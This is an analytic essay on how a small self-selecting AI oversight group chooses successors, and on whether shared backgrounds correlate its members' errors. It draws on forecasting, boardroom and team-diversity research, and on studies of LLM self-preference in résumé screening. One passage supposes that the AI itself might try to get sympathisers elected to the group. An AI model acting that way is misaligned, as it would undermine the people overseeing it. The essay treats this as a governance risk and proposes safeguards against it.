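Premises 1 and 2 supply separate motives, uncertainty (Kanter) and guarding advantage (the closure theorists), so the argument can still hold if one of them fails. It also needs premise 3, the preference claim; premise 4, which extends the resemblance claim over time; and premise 5, the harm claim. Someone who gave each of these three an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should give the whole argument only about 51%.

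### Premise 1: merit is hard to judge in advance

An overseer needs good judgement about how likely an AI is to do serious harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a 2022 tournament held partly to find out whether anyone can test for that judgement in advance. The 169 participants, a mix of subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding prediction records), forecast both near events and the risk of human catastrophe by 2100. Their accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions that now have known answers had almost no correlation with how large they thought the long-run risks were. A group that recruited the most accurate forecasters would still not know whose view of those risks to trust.

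A forecasting test could still keep weak candidates off a shortlist. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The test would help much less in choosing among shortlisted candidates, because the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. Likeness therefore has the most room to influence that final choice.

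Even years of service provide little evidence of how good overseers are. Suppose the chance of a disaster each year is 2% under good overseers and 4% under poor ones. Good overseers then get through ten years without a disaster 82% of the time, and poor ones 66% of the time. Someone who initially thought a group equally likely to be good or poor should be only 55% confident that it is good after a decade without a disaster. Incumbents will therefore find it hard to learn from their past appointments.

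When records are this uninformative, choosing an acquaintance can be sensible. UNSW BusinessThink's *Boardroom connections* describes research on chief executives who had once worked with a director of the company that hired them. These executives brought shareholders no advantage in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where companies must disclose a lot about executives' backgrounds. In continental Europe, where companies must disclose less, the connected executives did better. Candidates for an AI oversight group would probably be closer to the European executives, although running a company and forecasting are quite different from overseeing an AI.

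### Premise 2: the seat carries power worth guarding

Designers can remove most of the material rewards. Anthropic's trustees elect directors through shares that have almost no financial value, and Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, calls the trustees "financially disinterested". When the number of seats is fixed, a newcomer also doesn't leave the other members with a smaller portion. For both reasons, the members seem to have little to protect.

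They still have influence over the AI, which may matter more than money to people who care how it is used. Suppose three members want to let the AI run laboratory experiments without supervision and two do not. If one of the two leaves, the three can elect another supporter and make their policy harder to reverse. If one of the three leaves, the remaining four are evenly split, and the new member will have the deciding vote on the policy. Neither side can impose its candidate, so they may settle on somebody whose views neither side knows.

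In either case the incumbents care whether a candidate agrees with them, and sex or schooling hardly matters.

Companies provide some evidence that people use power to shape appointments. *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (Fracassi and Tate, 2012) studied 2,083 large American companies between 2000 and 2007 and found that those with more powerful chief executives were more likely to add outside directors who already had ties to the chief executive. This might only mean that such people were easy to find. Because the board supervises the chief executive, the finding is also better evidence of how an AI's makers might influence their overseers than of how the overseers would choose new members themselves.

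### Premise 3: incumbents lean on likeness

When company boards choose directors, they seem to rely more on acquaintance than on similarity. Cai and colleagues found that professional ties affected who became a director, and most new directors had them, but educational and social ties had little effect. The connected directors often brought skills that the board lacked. The American academies are another counterexample, since their mostly male members have recently favoured women. If incumbents can correct for one kind of similarity once they notice and care about it, an AI oversight group could do the same.

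Acquaintances tend to be alike, and members can count the women in their group much more easily than they can notice the unexamined assumptions they share. An oversight group would also have an unusually good excuse for choosing people who agree with it. A trustee of a hospital charity can hold almost any view about medicine, but someone who thinks that AI could never be dangerous looks unqualified to guard against the danger. Incumbents might come to see milder disagreements the same way.

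The premise is therefore fairly plausible for opinion and career but weak for sex. Academies have hundreds of voters, and company directors answer at least formally to shareholders, so neither is a close model for five people who answer to nobody.

### Premise 4: the likeness lasts

In the earlier calculation, the original majority on a board of five lasted about 10 replacements under neutral choice and 272 when the majority picked its own type nine times in ten. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, finds that a small majority needs a strong preference for its own type to sustain itself. In the model, a team of twelve contains two types of member, and each vacancy attracts 60 applicants. Every member scores the applicants, adding a bonus for those of their own type, and the team hires the applicant with the highest average score.

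When the majority holds seven of the twelve seats, it also accounts for seven in twelve departures, so it grows only if it fills more than seven in twelve vacancies. That requires a bonus of more than about 0.9 standard deviations of the applicants' true quality. A member applying a bonus that large would rate an average applicant of their own type as highly as an applicant of the other type who is better than four-fifths of the field, and few incumbents are likely to be that partial.

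Weaker preferences still slow the return to balance. A team that starts at nine to three typically takes 12 replacements to return to balance with no bonus and 56 with a bonus of one standard deviation. The bonus that a seven-to-five majority needs falls from about 1.4 standard deviations with ten applicants to about 0.7 with five hundred, because the best of five hundred are nearly equal and a small bonus can decide between them. Advertising a seat more widely may therefore help a majority entrench itself if the group does nothing about its members' preferences. Arbuzov did not estimate the size of the bonus from any real panel.

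For an AI group, the timing of decisions and turnover may matter more than any preference for similar members. Suppose that the most important decisions about powerful AI fall within five years and that one of the five seats opens each year. Even if members chose replacements without favouring people like themselves, about a third of the founders' original excess over the candidate pool would remain at the end (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But turnover can be much faster, as at Anthropic's trust, where four of the five founding trustees left within about three years.

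### Premise 5: the likeness makes oversight worse

Suppose each of the five members estimates how likely a new version of the AI is to cause serious harm, and the group acts on the average. If one member is too worried about cyberattacks and another is too relaxed about them, their errors partly cancel. But if all five learned the subject in the same laboratory and wrongly believe that a certain safety test is reliable, averaging does not remove the mistake.

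Let each member's error have a variance of 1, and let *r* be the correlation between any two members' errors. The variance of the average of *n* members' errors is then *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. For independent members it would be 1/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would do as well as the group:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five members whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Doubling the group to ten raises this only to 1.8, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) includes a proof that no number of members can raise it above 1/*r*, which here is 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown more generally, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

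Shared error also makes a group too sure of itself. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong together about once in twenty million questions. If the underlying tendencies that make them right or wrong correlate at 0.5, it happens about once in 66. The same model gives these results for five people answering yes-or-no questions:

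| | Independent members | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 84% | 74% |
| All five agree | 17% | 42% |
| The group is wrong when all five agree | 1.4% | 13% |

The correlated group is right only slightly more often than one person, who would be right 70% of the time, but it is unanimous more than twice as often as a group of independent members would be. Its members are likely to take this agreement as a sign of their competence.

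A varied group can be as accurate as a uniform one even if its members are somewhat less accurate individually. If recruiting more widely cut the correlation between members' errors from 0.5 to 0.2, the average of five estimates would be just as accurate with each member's typical error 29% larger. If their errors grew by more than that, the varied group's average would be less accurate.

This argument depends on shared errors, but people with similar backgrounds do not necessarily make the same mistakes, and people with different backgrounds can. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters in its tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across the whole tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard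 deviation, but on this question no mixture of the two groups would have come close. The members of an oversight group could likewise all underestimate the AI, even if they included a judge, a physicist and a nurse.

### Does diversity trump ability?

Advocates of varied groups often cite a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". A small example, adapted from one in Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows the idea. Suppose that a safety plan can be worth 25, 50, 75 or 100 points. Ana can improve a 25-point plan to 50 and a 75-point plan to 100, but she is stuck at 50. Ben can only turn 50 into 75, and Cara can only turn 25 into 50. Averaged over the four possible starting plans, Ana alone ends with 75 points, and Ben and Cara with about 69 each. When they work in pairs,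 they take turns until neither can improve the plan:

| Pair | Average result |
|---|---|
| Ana and an exact copy of Ana | 75 |
| Ana and Cara | 75 |
| Ben and Cara | 81 |
| Ana and Ben | 100 |

Ben and Cara are equally good alone, but Cara adds nothing to a team with Ana, who can already do everything Cara can. Ben and Cara together do better than Ana and Cara, although Ana is the strongest of the three.

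Hong and Page's theorem is about much larger groups. It assumes that every problem solver gets stuck somewhere, that someone in the pool can improve any plan that isn't the best, and that one solver is better than all the others. It also assumes an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver. If the group of best individuals comes from a large enough draw, it will consist entirely of copies of the top solver, who sometimes gets stuck. A large enough random group will include at least one copy of every solver, so it will always find the best plan.

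In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson (2014) objects that the theorem is trivial once its errors are corrected, since its assumptions nearly state its conclusion. Thompson also argues that it has no bearing on hiring, because employers cannot clone their best applicant fifty times. Hong and Page had run a simulation in which ten solvers picked at random from 6,840 beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced that result but found that groups designed to be as different as possible did worse than a typical random group, so on this reading the random groups' success came from randomness. Romaniega replaces the assumptions with ones meant to be more realistic and derives the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity, but does not dismiss diversity as a factor.

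These criticisms are right about the theorem, which gives premise 5 almost no support. The example with Ana and Ben still holds because it needs no clones, but it shows only what can happen when members get stuck in different places. It also assumes that Ana, Ben and Cara agree on what each plan is worth, which matters a great deal for an oversight group. The benefit comes from people who use different methods but agree about the goal. If Ben thought that Ana's improvement was a step backwards, the pair might never get past 50.

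The value of diversity also depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability for estimating quantities, while ability mattered more for hard technical problems. Overseers would have to do both, because they would need to estimate risks and understand why a safety test had failed.

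### What studies of real teams found

In studies of real teams, more diverse teams perform only slightly better on average, which suggests that likeness does not make groups much worse at their work. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) pooled 2,638 results from 615 reports in many languages. The average correlation between diversity and performance was 0.024, which means that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams would perform better slightly less than 51% of the time. The correlation was 0.014 for demographic traits such as sex and age, 0.020 for cognitive ones such as education, and 0.042 for job-related ones such as function and length of service.

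The link was stronger for research and development teams, at 0.058, but this only raises the figure to about 52%. Diversity in personal values had no significant link with performance. An earlier meta-analysis by Triana and colleagues, as summarised by Wallrich and colleagues, also found no link between performance and differences in personality, values and culture, but it found more conflict in teams whose members differed in these ways. *It's about the process, not the product*, which covers 38,304 teams, reports that members of demographically diverse teams were more inclined to sort one another into social categories.

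Results vary widely around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that most true correlations lie between about −0.17 and 0.22, so diversity helps some teams and hurts others. About 43% of their data concerned top management teams, which resemble an oversight group in seniority, but researchers often judged those teams by the company's financial results, which depend on many other things. "Cognitive diversity" mostly meant differences in the level or subject of members' education. Hardly any of this research measures whether members make the same mistakes, or how often a team catches a rare and serious one.

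The meta-analyses therefore do not refute premise 5, but they remove the easiest argument for it, which is that diversity generally benefits groups. Anyone who argues that an AI oversight group would suffer because its members are alike has to show that their errors would be correlated.

Evidence from company boards, whose work is closer to oversight, points to a different danger, which is that overseers may have ties to the person they oversee. Fracassi and Tate found that companies gained value when a director with ties to the chief executive died or retired, compared with companies that lost an unconnected director. Boards with more such ties also approved takeover bids that lost shareholders an average of $473 million, $354 million more than other companies' bids. The damage was concentrated in companies whose shareholders had weak rights, so other checks can partly make up for a friendly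 board.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether appointing acquaintances harms a company by making the board think alike. In a summary of an early version of their study, they report little evidence that it does. For an AI group, ties to the company that builds the AI are therefore more worrying than five members with similar careers.

### The case for likeness

A group that can shut down an AI may have to decide within hours. Members who trust one another and share a vocabulary can decide faster than people who first have to establish what they each mean by "safe". Loyalty to a purpose is another reason to choose like-minded people. Anthropic's trust is legally a "purpose trust", which, as Morley and colleagues explain, exists to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. No beneficiary will complain if the trustees lose interest in that purpose, so it helps if the trustees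 believe in it.

Incumbents also have to worry that a company, a foreign government or conceivably the AI itself might try to get sympathisers elected. Suppose an outside interest has a 20% chance of capturing any one seat when the group recruits openly and 5% when incumbents choose only people they have known for years. If the five seats are independent, its chance of capturing at least three is 5.8% with open recruitment and 0.12%, about one-fiftieth as high, when incumbents choose only people they know.

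Co-optation makes capture less likely but also harder to reverse. Once infiltrators have a majority, the same closure protects them, because three captured members can elect the fourth and the fifth, and no outsider has a vote to stop them.

Screening candidates for commitment can also count against those who interpret the group's purpose differently. Suppose the stated purpose is to keep the AI safe for humanity, and the incumbents take this to mean preventing sudden catastrophes. A candidate argues that it also means preventing people from gradually losing their say over important decisions, and that the group has neglected this for years. The incumbents may think she does not really share the purpose.

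Suppose that 80 of 100 candidates accept the incumbents' reading of the group's purpose, 10 are committed to the purpose but think the incumbents have misread it, and 10 secretly want to abandon it. A screen that rejects nine-tenths of the people who openly disagree will remove nine of the ten honest critics. It may catch few of the ten infiltrators, because they have every reason to say they agree. Losing the critics does little harm if the incumbents' reading is right, but if it is wrong, the group has turned away nearly everyone who would have pointed this out, and nobody left inside is well placed to notice.

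A group can reduce this problem by judging candidates' commitment by what they have done, such as giving up a job or money for the cause, rather than by whether they agree with current policy. It could also ask every finalist to make the best case that the group is failing its purpose, and count a good answer in their favour. A well-prepared infiltrator could still pass both tests. Someone outside the group also needs the power to enforce its purpose. At Anthropic's trust, the company and certain large, long-standing groups of stockholders have that power, which is odd because the trust's purpose is meant to protect the public from the company's mistakes.

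### When an AI screens the candidates

An oversight group with hundreds of applicants might ask an AI to draw up the shortlist. This could introduce a new kind of similarity among members even if they did not prefer people like themselves. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several language models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. They then asked the models to choose between versions of the same résumé. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for differences in quality. The major models scored between 67% and 82% on the study's measure of bias.

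In simulated recruitment for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The models were less consistent when choosing between their own writing and another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own résumés over those of two other models, while GPT-4o had no consistent preference. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently.

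Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to models' ability to recognise their own style. They reduced it by 17% to 63% when they told a model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combined its vote with those of smaller models that recognise their own writing less well.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem than style, which five members could deal with by reading the applications themselves. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model that marks other models' answers accepts wrong ones when it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same developer. It could also overrate a human candidate who learned about AI safety by talking to it. If the group oversees that same model, selection would favour people who share its errors and are therefore least likely to catch them. This has not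 been tested on human candidates, but it would only require them to pick up some of the model's mistakes.

Using several models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. After adjusting for shared errors, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Human annotators' errors were less alike, and they scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across Kohli's three sets of questions. An oversight group would be safer if it used AI to find candidates and check their eligibility but left the ranking to people.

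### What outsiders could observe

The argument makes predictions that outsiders could check if the group published a few facts about each appointment:

| What to record | Prediction if the argument is right | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Successors with an earlier professional tie to an incumbent | A much larger share than among equally qualified candidates | Incumbents have better information about people they know |
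| Selection criteria | Newcomers are most like incumbents when the criteria are vaguest | The vaguest posts attract the narrowest pool |
| Votes with at least one dissenter | They become rarer as successors replace founders | The questions have become easier |
| Successors who had publicly criticised the group | Few or none | Critics rarely want the job |

Boards of the largest American companies provide a rough benchmark for ties. In the early version of their study, Cai and colleagues found that 94% of new directors on those boards had a direct or indirect tie to the board, compared with 26% of potential candidates. If the share of new members with such ties in a new oversight group were near 26% over ten or more appointments, that would be good evidence against premise 3.

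Five independent members who are each right 95% of the time will all agree on 77% of yes-or-no questions, so a low rate of dissent can be a sign of skill. Arbuzov points out that a common bias also makes judges agree, so agreement cannot reveal what they share. Repeated judgements of cases with known answers can reveal it. The group could give its members some past decisions about AI whose results they do not know, and check whether they make mistakes on the same ones.

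Observers could also try to separate the two motives. Suppose candidates attended meetings for a year without a vote. If incumbents favor people like themselves because they are uncertain about candidates, they should care less about similarity after that year. If they are guarding their influence, hearing a candidate disagree with them for a year should make them more reluctant to admit that person.

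### Remedies for each premise

If merit is hard to judge, the group can at least set its criteria and their weights before anyone suggests a name. Otherwise, members can pick a favorite first and then give the most weight to that person's strengths. Finalists could also work through the same past cases, with members scoring the answers separately, though old cases may be a poor guide to a new kind of AI.

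A founding document could give members less reason to guard their seats by limiting them to a single term, barring them from working for the AI's maker for some years afterwards, and forbidding them to enlarge their own powers. Members would still have an interest in finding allies.

Selectors who must publish specific reasons for their choices find it harder to favour people like themselves. India's collegium published reasons so general that outsiders learned little from them. An oversight group could explain how each successor met each criterion, disclose any ties to incumbents and let outsiders propose names. Requiring every shortlist to include someone from an underrepresented group, known as the Rooney Rule, carries a less obvious risk. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Farajollahzadeh and colleagues in which such a rule could backfire when interview places were scarce and early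 information about candidates was poor.

Changing who selects new members can stop a majority from perpetuating itself. In Arbuzov's model, a hiring panel with equal numbers of both types favours neither, however strong its members' preferences, because those preferences cancel out. In practice, though, it may be impossible to balance a panel this way because nobody has thought to record the division that matters.

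Filling some seats from outside addresses both persistence and shared error. Replacing two of the five members, whose errors correlate at 0.5, with outsiders whose errors correlate at only 0.1 with everyone else's would make the group's average judgement worth about 2.7 independent people instead of about 1.7. No number of additional insiders could raise it that far. The gain depends on the insiders listening, since they could still outvote the newcomers three to two. Written judgements before each discussion and a right to publish dissents would make the outsiders harder to ignore.

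A hostile appointer also couldn't take control by filling only the two outside seats out of five. Still, a different institution should fill each seat, perhaps a scientific academy and a court, because two people from one institution may share its mistakes as well as its interests. If those two people's errors correlated at 0.5, the group would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent people instead of 2.7.
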